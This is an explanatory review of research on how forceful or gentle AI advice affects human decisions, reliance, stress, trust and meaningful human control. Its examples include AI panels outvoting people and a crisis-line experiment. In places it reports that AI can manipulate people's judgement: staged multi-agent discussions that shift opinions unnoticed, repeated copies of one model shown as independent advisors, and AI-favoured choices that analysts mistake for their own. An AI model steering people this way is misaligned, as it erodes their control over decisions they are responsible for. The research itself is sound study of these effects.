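# Forceful and gentle AI advice: effects on human decisions and human control

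## What makes AI advice forceful, and how its effects are measured

An AI advisor is an AI system that advises a person on a decision the person is formally responsible for making. Clinicians use such systems in diagnosis, judges in setting bail, and personnel managers in hiring. Forceful advice pushes the person toward one course of action through command, insistence, certainty or volume. Gentle advice informs or suggests, and makes it easy to choose otherwise. How forceful the advice is can affect what people decide, how strained they feel, how much they trust the AI and how well they think they did. Strong enough pressure also puts in doubt whether the person keeps meaningful human control, which means that the decision responds to human reasons and that some person can understand it and be held responsible for it.

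A worker on a mental health crisis line reads the summary of a call about a man in distress and must decide whether to send medical help or the police. If the man is violent, he may injure the medical crew, but a police visit may endanger him if he is not. An AI system that has processed the same summary might tell the worker to "send the police", which is a prescriptive recommendation because it names the action to take. It might instead tell the worker that "this call shows a risk of violence", which is a descriptive flag because it reports a fact or a risk without naming an action. The same model can produce either message from the same assessment of the call. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment based on almost exactly this pair of messages.

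### Six ways to add force

Naming the action to take is only one way to make advice more forceful. Designers can vary at least six features of an advisor, and can change one without changing the others.

| Feature | Gentle version on the crisis line | Forceful version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's share of the work | The worker reads the call and decides; the AI checks afterwards | The AI reads the call and dispatches unless the worker steps in |
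| Naming an action | "This call shows a risk of violence" | "Send the police" |
| Wording | "You might consider the police" | "You must send the police" |
| Expressed certainty | "Possibly violent, but calls like this are hard to judge" | "Violent, 99% certain" |
| Persistence | The message appears once | The message returns each time the worker picks medical help |
| Number of advisors | One system | Three systems with the same answer |

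The AI's share of the work determines how much the person has left to do, though the message itself may not change. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, describe a common arrangement in which the AI collects the data, interprets it and proposes an action, and the person comes in at the end as a safety check. They argue that people who skip forming their own judgement often fall into overreliance, which means acting on AI advice that is wrong. An AI can also shape the outcome before it offers any advice, by selecting which cases reach a person. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies of human-AI teams, in which one or more people and one or more AI systems work on a shared task. It describes some teams in which the AI passes people the cases that it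 cannot complete or that fall below its confidence threshold.

More forceful wording does not guarantee a larger effect. Controlling language such as "you must" tells people they have no choice, and it can set off reactance, in which people get angry and come up with counter-arguments because their freedom to choose seems threatened. Certainty is separate from tone, since a polite message can express great certainty. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered both users' trust and their agreement with the answers. Persistence becomes relevant only once the person has disagreed. Several advisors add force only if they agree with each other. When three systems conflict, the worker is left to choose between them. Three copies of one model repeat the advice without adding evidence.

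Many comparisons mix these features. "You must send the police, 99% certain" differs from "this call shows a risk of violence" in naming an action, in wording and in certainty. An experiment comparing the two could show that the combination matters, but not which feature a designer should change.

Force also differs from influence, which is how far the AI changes what the person or team decides or does, by whatever means. An experiment by Yazan and colleagues illustrates the difference. They asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood-barrier project, then had them chat with an AI assistant. The assistant's instructions ruled out recommending a course of action or openly disagreeing with the experts. It could only present counter-arguments and invite people to think again. This was gentle advice by most rows of the table above, but in every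 version of the assistant, most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The participants knew nothing about the project beforehand, which probably made them easy to persuade.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

Most of the evidence on advice comes from one experimental design. Participants answer a case on their own, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Because researchers record the first answer, they know what each person would have chosen without the AI and can measure how far the advice moved them.

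Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a person guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an advisor says 600 km, and the person revises the guess to 460 km. The guess moved 60 km of the 200 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 60/200, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

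*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, most of them in studies where the judge and the advisor never met. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% towards those with neutral descriptions and 48% towards those who sounded expert. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy, so a weight near 0.5, which means moving halfway towards the advice, would often be sensible. The typical weight is about 0.3, which means that people favour their own view too much. Of the features coded, which included the number of advisors and whether the judge could decline the advice, only the description of the advisor uniquely predicted the overall weight. If a study compares a forceful AI system with a gentle one and the forceful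 one is also described as more expert, the description may therefore account for the difference in their effects.

A mean weight of 0.3 may come from a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from one in which three people in ten adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. A researcher who looked only at the mean could not tell that the advice had entirely replaced some people's judgement in the second group. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) discusses this problem, which the psychologists Soll and Larrick had raised earlier.

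The crisis-line worker must choose between police and medics, with no option in between. For choices like this, researchers use the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a worker who had already chosen the police and then sees "send the police" ends up with the same answer whether or not the message influenced them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance, meaning whether the person acts on the AI's advice, cannot be inferred when the first decision and the advice are the same.

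This design is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them people decided before they saw the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out that many decisions outside the laboratory include no independent human judgement before the AI's recommendation arrives, and that people who do commit to a first guess may anchor on it. A worker who sees "send the police" before reading the call has no earlier choice to defend, so laboratory results may understate the effect of forceful advice at work. The experiments also differ from workplaces in that 20 of the 22 recruited novices and seven simulated the AI.

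### Switching to right advice and switching to wrong advice

A switch fraction of 60% could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether people switched in the cases where the AI was right. When a person and the AI disagree over two options, exactly one of them is right, so switching either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The two rates that matter are therefore how often people switch when the AI is right and how often they switch when it is wrong.

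The research literature uses less transparent names for these rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of disagreements with a right AI in which the person switches to its answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of disagreements with a wrong AI in which the person keeps their own answer, so it equals one minus the rate of switching to wrong advice. People show appropriate reliance when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, so that they often switch to right advice and rarely to wrong advice.

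Over-reliance rates depend on the denominator, which can differ between studies. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the correct first answers that people gave up because of the AI, divided by all disagreements, including those in which the AI was right and over-reliance was impossible. If a person disagrees with the AI 40 times, the AI is wrong in 15 of those cases, and the person gives in to 3 of the 15, the rate is 7.5% by this definition. It is 20% if the denominator is only the 15 cases in which the AI was wrong.

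Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of either rate. In Srivastava and Feigh's study of 180 people working with an AI recommender, some saw background information about the task and some saw a one-sentence explanation of the AI's choice. The two aids produced equal agreement with the AI on final decisions, but people with the background information over-relied less and were better at saying where the AI went wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot in which 121 lay people judged loan applications with an AI that was wrong on 4 of 12. When the screen also showed the expected profit or loss of each option, people tended to follow the AI more, even though the screen gave no commands, and the increase was larger where the AI was wrong. These findings are preliminary, but measuring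 agreement alone would have made the extra figures look helpful.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the distinction to measure losses in decision-making. Their benchmark is how well an ideally rational decision-maker would do on the same task with the same information. They split the human shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish the cases where following it is wise. Changing how forceful the advice is can correct the first kind of loss, but people need help judging individual cases to correct the second.

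### One hundred cases

An invented example shows how the rates combine. A person faces 100 two-option cases and would get 70 right alone. The AI gets 80 right. They disagree on 40 cases, of which the AI gets 25 right and the person 15. They agree on the other 60, where both are right in 55 and both are wrong in 5.

With a gentle advisor, the person switches in 15 of the 25 cases where the AI is right and in 3 of the 15 where it is wrong. The person's own score of 70 therefore rises by 15 and falls by 3, ending at 82. With a forceful advisor, the person switches in 22 of the 25 cases and 13 of the 15, for a final score of 70 + 22 − 13, or 79.

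With the same person and an AI that is right in 95 cases, there are 31 disagreements, and the AI is right in 28 of them. If people switch their answers at the same rates as before, the team gets about 86 cases right with the gentle advisor and about 92 with the forceful one.

| | AI right in 80 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agree, both right | 55 | 67 |
| Person and AI agree, both wrong | 5 | 2 |
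| They disagree and the AI is right | 25 | 28 |
| They disagree and the person is right | 15 | 3 |
| Final score with the gentle advisor | 82 | about 86 |
| Final score with the forceful advisor | 79 | about 92 |

More forceful advice moves the team's accuracy towards the AI's own. If the person adopts every piece of advice, the team scores the same as the AI would alone, 80 or 95. Only gentle advice from the weaker AI achieves what researchers call complementarity, where the team does better than the AI would alone.

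Schoeffer and colleagues derived formulas for how tight this constraint is, based on adherence, the share of final answers that match the AI's. With the 80%-accurate AI, the gentle advisor produces 78% adherence, from 60 agreements and 18 switches. The team score can then fall anywhere between 58 and 98, depending on which advice the person rejects. The forceful advisor produces 95% adherence, which narrows the range to between 75 and 85, so good or bad judgment about which advice to reject makes much less difference.

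The same formulas show that gentle advice can limit a team's accuracy when the AI is strong. A team that follows a 95%-accurate AI in fewer than 90% of cases must score below the AI alone, however well the person chooses when to overrule it. In the example, the team with the gentle advisor follows the AI in about 86% of cases, so it could not have reached 95% accuracy no matter which cases the person switched on.

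Whether the forceful or the gentle advisor works better depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree, which can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. The first AI is right in 80% of all cases but in only 25 of 40 disagreements, or 62.5%. The second is right in 28 of 31 disagreements, about 90%. With the switching rates used here, the forceful advisor works better when the AI is right in more than about 70% of disagreements. This threshold would be different for other people and other messages, but anyone with records of past disagreements and their outcomes can calculate it.

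The example makes two simplifications that matter in practice. First, it assumes that switching rates stay the same when the AI improves. Research that Schoeffer and colleagues describe found that people quickly come to over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that does not. Second, the example treats every error as equally bad. On the crisis line, sending police to a harmless man and sending medics to a violent one can cause different harms, so a team with a higher score could still do more damage.

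### Stress, workload and perceived performance

The score doesn't measure what the work was like for the person, so researchers also measure stress, either by asking people or by using sensors. They often ask with a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark how stressed they feel. The sensors mostly record the heart and the skin. Heart rate rises with arousal. According to the guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall under stress. Skin conductance rises with sweating, which the body's fight-or-flight system controls. Sensors remain uncommon even in research on stress. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a 2025 review of 46 studies of people who work beside collaborative robots, found that six used heart-rate variability and five used skin conductance.

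These measures of stress do not always agree. In *From stress to success* (2026), a study of teams practising resuscitation on a manikin, average heart rate rose from about 80 beats a minute beforehand to 96 during the exercise, then fell to 81 afterwards, while average skin conductance kept rising after the exercise ended. Heart-rate variability was on average higher during the exercise, the opposite of what stress should produce, though the margins of error overlapped. Chest compressions are also hard physical work, which makes it difficult to attribute changes in the heart measures to stress. *Conceptualizing "Noaiphobia"* (2026), a pilot with 18 students who wrote with and without AI help, found only a loose relation between changes in heart rate and changes in reported stress, with a correlation of 0.44 that was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to settle the matter,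 but anyone claiming that forceful advice is stressful should say which measure they used.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a standard questionnaire for workload, the mental effort and time pressure that people feel a task imposes. People separately rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The separate ratings matter when advice is forceful, because an AI that names the action could give the worker less to think about but more to be annoyed about, and a single total might then show no change. The ratings diverged in Srivastava and Feigh's study, where both decision aids raised mental demand but hardly changed frustration.

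Perceived performance is how well people think they, the AI or the team did. Researchers ask people to rate each and compare the ratings with the actual scores. The performance item in the NASA-TLX covers only the person's own work, so studies of human-AI teams need further questions, which are not yet standard. Wang and colleagues found that studies measured satisfaction with AI teammates in different ways and that the field lacks validated, widely accepted scales for many such judgements. Confidence, a related measure, can change without any change in behaviour. In the flood-barrier experiment, a warm tone and a tailored explanation each reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts, but neither detectably changed how many people reversed their decision.

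### Why trust and reliance part

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) summarises several known faults in the most widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. The survey draws overly positive answers, its wording is too general to fit particular uses, and like most of its successors it measures how trustworthy the system seems more than how willing the person is to depend on it. Some researchers have used heart rate instead, on the theory that people relax beside a teammate they can count on, but a calm pulse could equally result from an easy task.

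Kopka and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire about trust in a specific piece of health advice and tested it on 385 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of symptoms, chose emergency care, an ordinary appointment or self-care, then saw advice from an AI model and chose again. They measured reliance by whether people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Scores on the new questionnaire tracked switching more closely than scores on existing general trust scales.

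Even a better questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people do, because trust is an attitude toward a whole system that builds up over time, while reliance happens case by case. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A crisis-line worker with a queue of callers may follow an AI they trust little, and an experienced colleague may trust the same AI but still go with their own reading of the call. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more.

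Reported trust and use of advice can also respond differently to the same change in the AI. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), an automated aid became more reliable over time for one group of users and less reliable for another. In both groups, people's use of its advice followed the change, but their reported trust stayed the same. A trust survey alone would have missed this change in behavior.

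Where trust does predict reliance, it may predict reliance on wrong advice as well as right advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment with dermatologists, found that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much weight they gave the AI's advice. Dermatologists with more trust more often switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, but they also more often gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

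## How much say the AI should have in the team

An AI's say in a team's decision can range from small, when it checks a decision a person has already made, to large, when two AIs can outvote the person. The most useful experiment would randomly assign people to a high-influence or low-influence AI, then record their stress, their trust and how well they thought the team did. No published experiment appears to have recorded all three together, so the answer has to come from studies that each cover part of the question.

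### Rising and falling influence

The closest study is *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, by Christopher Flathmann and colleagues (2023). They varied how much influence an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources, and this influence could grow or shrink over time. On a crisis line, shared resources would include the ambulances on duty.

People's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew, while reducing its influence could spur them to do better. This may be because people get fewer chances to learn the work when the AI does more of it.

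Highly influential AI teammates also made the work feel more mentally demanding, which may surprise a manager who expects people to have less to do when the AI does more. A worker who shares ambulances with a very active AI has to keep track of which ones it has sent out and may have to change plans in response.

People's acceptance of the AI did not consistently follow either effect. They accepted an AI teammate when it used its influence in ways that served their personal goals. A manager who only asked staff whether they liked working with the AI could therefore miss that they had stopped improving. *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (Flathmann and McNeese, 2022) describes a related experiment with 60 people, which found that people actively adapt to their AI teammates, even when those teammates change. Adapting helps a team run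 smoothly, but it could also lead people to give up tasks without anyone deciding they should.

*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (2022) had earlier measured trust, mental demand and perceived performance together in teams of two people and a software agent. It varied how reliable the agent was and how much it communicated, but not how much influence it had. An unreliable agent slowed people down and lowered perceived performance, with a borderline rise in mental demand, yet people accepted about as many suggestions from it as from a reliable one. When the agent communicated less, people trusted both the agent and their human teammate less. An AI's behaviour can therefore affect trust between the people in a team, which studies of one person and one AI cannot detect.

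A case for giving the AI more influence comes from Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. They trained an AI to steer its teammates in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative video game about running a kitchen. During training, the AI earned a reward whenever its action made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely:

influence reward = P(follow-up, given the situation and the AI's action) − P(follow-up, given the situation alone)

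Suppose the AI puts an ingredient on a counter, which raises the chance that a teammate soon cooks it from 30% to 70%. The reward is then 0.4. If the chance falls, the reward is zero. This kind of influence can still be useless. When the researchers tried rewarding hand-offs directly, some AIs learned to pass items back and forth without getting any cooking done. The researchers therefore added a second reward for moving the team towards patterns of play that had earned high scores in simulation.

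Teams performed better with the resulting AI than with AIs trained by competing methods, including in a study with 30 people who played in teams of two humans and one AI. The main measure was the team's score, so we cannot tell from the study whether the people became better cooks or came to depend on the AI to organise them.

Weak teams may have more to gain from an influential AI. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (2024) sorted teams by their potential for the task and for teamwork, and compared human and AI advisors. The AI advisors mainly benefited teams that were low on both. For a struggling team that will always have the AI, a higher score now could be worth some lost learning. That trade-off is worse for trainees and for anyone who must take over when the system fails.

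### When two AIs can outvote one person

When an AI teammate has a vote, a person can't ignore it the way they could ignore a bad advisor. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied AIs with votes in *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration*. According to Briefly's summary of the research, *When AI Overrules You*, 175 engineering undergraduates each worked through 30 bridge-design problems with two AI teammates. On each problem, all three proposed a design step and then cast equally weighted votes. The researchers varied how good the AIs were and whether they sided with or against the student.

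Under these rules the student's vote affects the result only when the two AIs disagree. If the AIs vote the same way on 90 problems out of 100, the student can change the outcome of at most ten. Two copies of the same model would probably agree even more often, so the student's vote would rarely affect the result, even though it counts equally.

The students showed no strong negative emotional reaction to being outvoted when the team's choice turned out better than their own. Conflict in all-human teams often causes bad feeling, so this seems like good news for AI teammates. But people who aren't irritated by losing every vote may also not complain that they no longer have a real say.

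The students' self-confidence did not consistently track whether the vote had produced a better or a worse design than their own. Briefly reports that confidence rose when poorly performing AIs outvoted them. However, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of related research, reports that people who can choose whether to accept an AI's suggestions often blame themselves for the AI's poor performance, lose confidence, and keep relying on bad advice. The two findings may be compatible, because someone who accepts a bad suggestion shares the blame for it, while someone who is outvoted can blame the voters for a bad bridge.

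Even one AI that was often wrong significantly hurt the team's performance. Equal votes make sense only if every voter is competent, so a manager who cannot vouch for each AI separately should keep them all as advisors rather than give them votes.

An AI can leave someone in the minority even if it has no formal vote. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) had pairs of teachers rank student essays with an AI called AESER. In seven groups, the AI and one teacher agreed and the other teacher did not. Five of the seven dissenters changed their rankings to match, and the other two moved closer. One recalled that she began to doubt her decision when she saw that the AI and her colleague agreed. The study cannot separate the AI's influence from the colleague's, since either alone might have been enough. Half of the teachers also said the AI was more credible because it had introduced itself as trained on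 about a thousand essays.

### Evidence or social pressure

People who go along with a majority may be treating its answers as evidence, which psychologists call informational influence. They may also want to gain the group's approval or avoid standing out, which is normative influence. The difference matters for an AI advisor because evidence can improve a decision, while social pressure gives people no new information.

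Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to measure the two separately. They asked 60 people to play an assistant physician choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. In each of 52 cases, participants saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three earlier clinicians, some human and some AI. Symptoms and diagnoses each pointed to the correct illness two-thirds of the time.

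Each item of evidence of this quality doubles the odds of the illness it points to. If one more item points to appendicitis than to the alternative, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A lead of two gives 4 to 1, or 80%, and a lead of three gives 8 to 1, or 89%. The odds should be the same whether the items came from people or machines.

Participants broadly followed the evidence. When it favoured one illness at 89%, they chose that illness 90% of the time. Their confidence rose with the strength of the evidence to a similar extent for human and AI advisors, though the small study could rule out only a large difference.

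To look for any extra pull from human advisors, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each source:

log odds of the final belief = bias + w₁ × symptom + w₂ × human advice + w₃ × AI advice

The log odds of each piece of evidence are multiplied by a weight, which a perfectly rational person would set at 1 for every source. Participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87. An AI's diagnosis therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.8 when it should have doubled them, while the symptom, which only the participant had received, multiplied them by about 2.7. The gap between human and AI advisors was widest when the evidence was evenly balanced and disappeared when it was strong. In balanced cases, people stuck with the symptom 69% of the time when one human agreed with it and two AIs did not, and 57% of the time when one AI agreed and two humans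 did not.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight on human advice to normative influence, but that may claim too much. The advisors were entries in a fictional medical record and no colleague was there to disapprove, so some participants may instead have doubted that the AI clinicians were as accurate as the instructions said. Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) show social pressure more clearly. People whose moral judgements differed from a human group's described their thinking in terms of humanity and empathy, and one suspected that frustration had led to agreeing with the majority. People who had disagreed with an AI did not regard it as a final authority, but some said its reasoning had changed how they saw the case.

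The second experiment by Zhong and colleagues is more relevant to workplaces, where advisors differ in quality. Fifty people saw three human advisors disagree with one AI, or three AIs disagree with one human, and a bar chart showed each advisor's accuracy, which ranged from 56% to 99%. The preference for humans disappeared, and people gave human and AI advice the same weight (0.30). They also considered the advisors' accuracy, not just how many were on each side. They followed the majority 75% of the time when its members were individually more accurate than the lone dissenter, and about 32% of the time when they were less accurate.

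Yet they used the information badly. They picked the more likely illness in 68% of cases, whether its probability was 56% or 99%. A weight of 0.30 means people treated a 99%-accurate advisor roughly as they should have treated an 80%-accurate one. The researchers suspect that accuracy figures and a headcount together were too much to process. If so, labeling a panel of advisors with their accuracy will not by itself protect people from a bad majority, and it may lead them to discount a good one.

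### Panels of AI advisors

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer to an easy visual question in 37% of trials. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether a panel of AIs has a similar effect on harder questions. In their main experiment, 260 people predicted a stranger's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each participant judged 50 cases alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, and people alone were right in 64%.

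Three AIs helped more than one AI did on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. There was no significant difference on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement within the panel mattered much more than its size. The figures below show how often people who initially disagreed with a three-AI panel switched to its answer, or to the majority's answer if one AI dissented.

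| Task | Panel right, all agree | Panel right, one dissents | Panel wrong, all agree | Panel wrong, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When one AI on a panel dissented, people switched to wrong advice about half as often and to right advice at least a third less often. Unanimity did little to help people tell good advice from bad. On the reoffending and dating tasks, they gave in to unanimous panels at least as often when the panel was wrong as when it was right. Some of these rates are based on few cases per person, so small differences between them may not be reliable.

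Participants who saw three AIs on the income task reported little pressure. Asked whether the AI had pressured them or seemed pushy, they gave an average of 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Yet they switched their answers 84% of the time when the AIs unanimously disagreed with them. They did, though, report feeling less in charge of their decisions than people who saw one AI or five. A second experiment, with 88 more people, presented the AIs in a more human-like way. This made the AIs seem more useful on some tasks but did not increase conformity on average.

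A unanimous panel deserves more weight when its members make independent mistakes. Three AIs that are each right 70% of the time, with fully independent errors, would all be right in 34.3% of cases and all be wrong in 2.7%, so their unanimous answers would be right about 93% of the time. Three copies of one model would always agree and be right 70% of the time, the same as one copy. Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. The AIs in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment learned from the same 500 cases, and commercial language models share much of their training data. A crisis-line worker who sees three systems recommend sending the police cannot tell from the screen how independent their errors are.

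Agreement among AIs can still be a useful signal when AIs that agree are more likely to be right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with the help of two AI agents. They switched to the AIs' answer more readily when the two agreed, and got more questions right. Tsuchiya and Baba found that accuracy improved when four of five AIs agreed, but not when the AIs split three to two, a split that confused some participants.

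A lone dissenter may also have an effect that appears only over several rounds of advice. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) asked people for their opinions five times during a discussion with several AI agents. On factual tasks, a united AI majority changed opinions fastest. A minority that kept to its position had less effect at first but sometimes produced slower, deeper changes. Opinions could also shift when people watched dissent gradually gain support among the agents. Anyone who controls all the agents could stage such a discussion without the person watching being able to tell.

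A designer should show any dissent from an AI. The designer should also present several runs of one model as one advisor, so that the screen does not show more advisors than there are independent opinions.

### AIs that talk too much

An AI with no vote can gain influence by taking up most of the conversation. A 2026 experiment compared 16 student teams that had an AI member with 17 all-human teams. The AI talked the most and added the least new information. People in its teams responded less to each other, which the researchers described as socially harmful, with effects on belonging and status. In a commentary on the paper, Scott Graffius argues that the evidence supports a narrower claim because it comes from 80 undergraduates who had just met, an 18-minute text chat, and one AI of low capability with a fixed personality. A more capable AI with a quieter style might behave quite differently.

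Other experiments had similar results. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI held one of the piloting roles. It spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, but the mixed teams communicated less in total than all-human teams, and the gap was clear when the task got harder. The researchers suggest that the reduced communication may have contributed to worse performance. *Coordinating Minds* (2026) randomly assigned students to teams with or without an AI, and the all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively. Here the harm comes from lost conversation between people, and it can happen even if the AI persuades no one. On a crisis line, a long AI summary could replace a conversation in which one worker tells another that something about the caller seemed odd.

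A designer can limit an AI's total talking time, which is easy to measure, but its influence over the words people use is harder to control. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) gave 20 teams (69 people) a complex puzzle and a scripted voice assistant. The assistant's hints were either helpful or useless, and its voice was either human or robotic. The researchers tracked what the teams called objects in the puzzle, such as "gems" or "diamonds", before and after the assistant used a term. They compared these changes with the names of objects the assistant had not mentioned, to account for the way any team settles on a shared vocabulary.

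After the assistant used a term for something central to the puzzle, the share of mentions that used its term rose by about 6 percentage points overall. With a human voice, the rise was 15 points when the hints were helpful and about 11 when they were useless. With a robotic voice, the share rose by about 6 points when the hints were helpful and did not rise when they were useless. For minor objects, teams adopted even the useless assistant's terms. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned.

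All of this happened even though the teams generally distrusted the assistant and 77% of participants did not see it as a team member. Judging by how often people said "we", the useless assistant also affected relations within the team. Teams seemed to unite against it when it had the robotic voice, and seemed less united when it had the human voice. These comparisons between voices are tentative because there were only five teams in each version.

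In another experiment by Riedl and colleagues, people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to write either warmly or formally. The participants later used some of its phrasing when they talked face to face with another person, without the AI. The researchers concede that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect. Shared words are often useful, and nobody has shown that using the AI's words made these teams decide badly. But if an AI calls a man "the aggressor" in its summary and the crisis team adopts the word, the AI has affected the decision before anyone asks for its recommendation.

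People can also mistake an AI's preference for their own. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 data analysts. In 86% of decisions about method, the analysts chose the option the AI had been told to favour, yet 52% of those surveyed thought the final recommendation mainly reflected their own judgement.

### Starting small and enlarging the role

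Giving the AI a small role lets a manager collect the records needed to judge whether a bigger role is safe. As long as people decide before they see the AI's answer, the team can count how often the two disagree and who turns out to be right. Once people see the AI's answer first, or the AI acts alone, the team no longer has independent human answers to compare with the AI's.

A team needs to record many disagreements before it can tell how often the AI is right. Suppose that, as in the invented example of 100 cases, a more forceful AI is worth having only if it is right in more than about 70% of disagreements. If it was right in 32 of the first 40, or 80%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, so the team can't yet tell whether it is above 70%. If it was right in 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A team that disagrees with its AI in two cases out of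 five would need about 250 cases to record 100 disagreements, and would have to wait longer if outcomes are slow to emerge.

Early impressions are a poor substitute for such records. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, that trust in AI tends to fall over time because people overestimate it at first. In the research Carnegie Mellon University summarises, teams with AI help designed better bridges than all-human teams at the start, but later did no better or even worse. A trial that ended after the first good weeks would have led people to give the AI too large a role.

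In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a history of helpful advice made an AI more persuasive later, but did not do the same for human advisors. Human advisors also had the clearer advantage when they argued for something true. An AI that has earned a larger formal role may therefore already have gained informal influence, and the larger role adds to it. Managers should keep checking how often people accept wrong advice after each increase in the AI's role, because the rate measured during the trial may no longer hold.

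The results of Flathmann and colleagues are a stronger reason for caution, since people stopped improving under the arrangement that "start small and enlarge" recommends. The conflict is partly about timing. An organisation learns about an AI over months and can reasonably give it more to do as the evidence comes in. But each new worker is still learning the job, and the AI's help for that worker should probably start large and shrink. A crisis line could do both by letting the AI handle more of the work overall while trainees take a growing share of calls with less and less help. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

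The AI's role also need not grow in every task at once. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of human-AI teams, finds that people accept more AI autonomy in routine, predictable phases of work and want less of it when the work becomes uncertain, involves delicate trade-offs or cannot be undone. Cyberattack response is a clear example, because later steps have larger and less certain consequences than earlier ones. On the crisis line, the AI could start by logging calls and checking addresses, and might later set the order of the queue. The decision to send police to a man in distress is uncertain and hard to reverse, so it should be among the last handed to the AI, if at all.

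## Whether the AI should recommend an action or only report what it sees

An AI that cannot dispatch anyone can still determine the response to most calls if workers do whatever it recommends. One remedy is to show a descriptive flag, which names no action, instead of a prescriptive recommendation. The best-known evidence for this remedy is the crisis-line experiment by Adam and colleagues.

### The crisis-line experiment

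In 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls about a man in a mental health emergency and chose between medical help and the police. The instructions told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. Across participants, the researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it said he was Muslim or left religion out.

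One group decided without AI. The other four groups saw output from GPT-2, an early language model. Two got a biased version, which suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and two got an unbiased version. It took only 2,000 short example sentences to make the model biased. For each version, one group saw recommendations ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and the other saw flags ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

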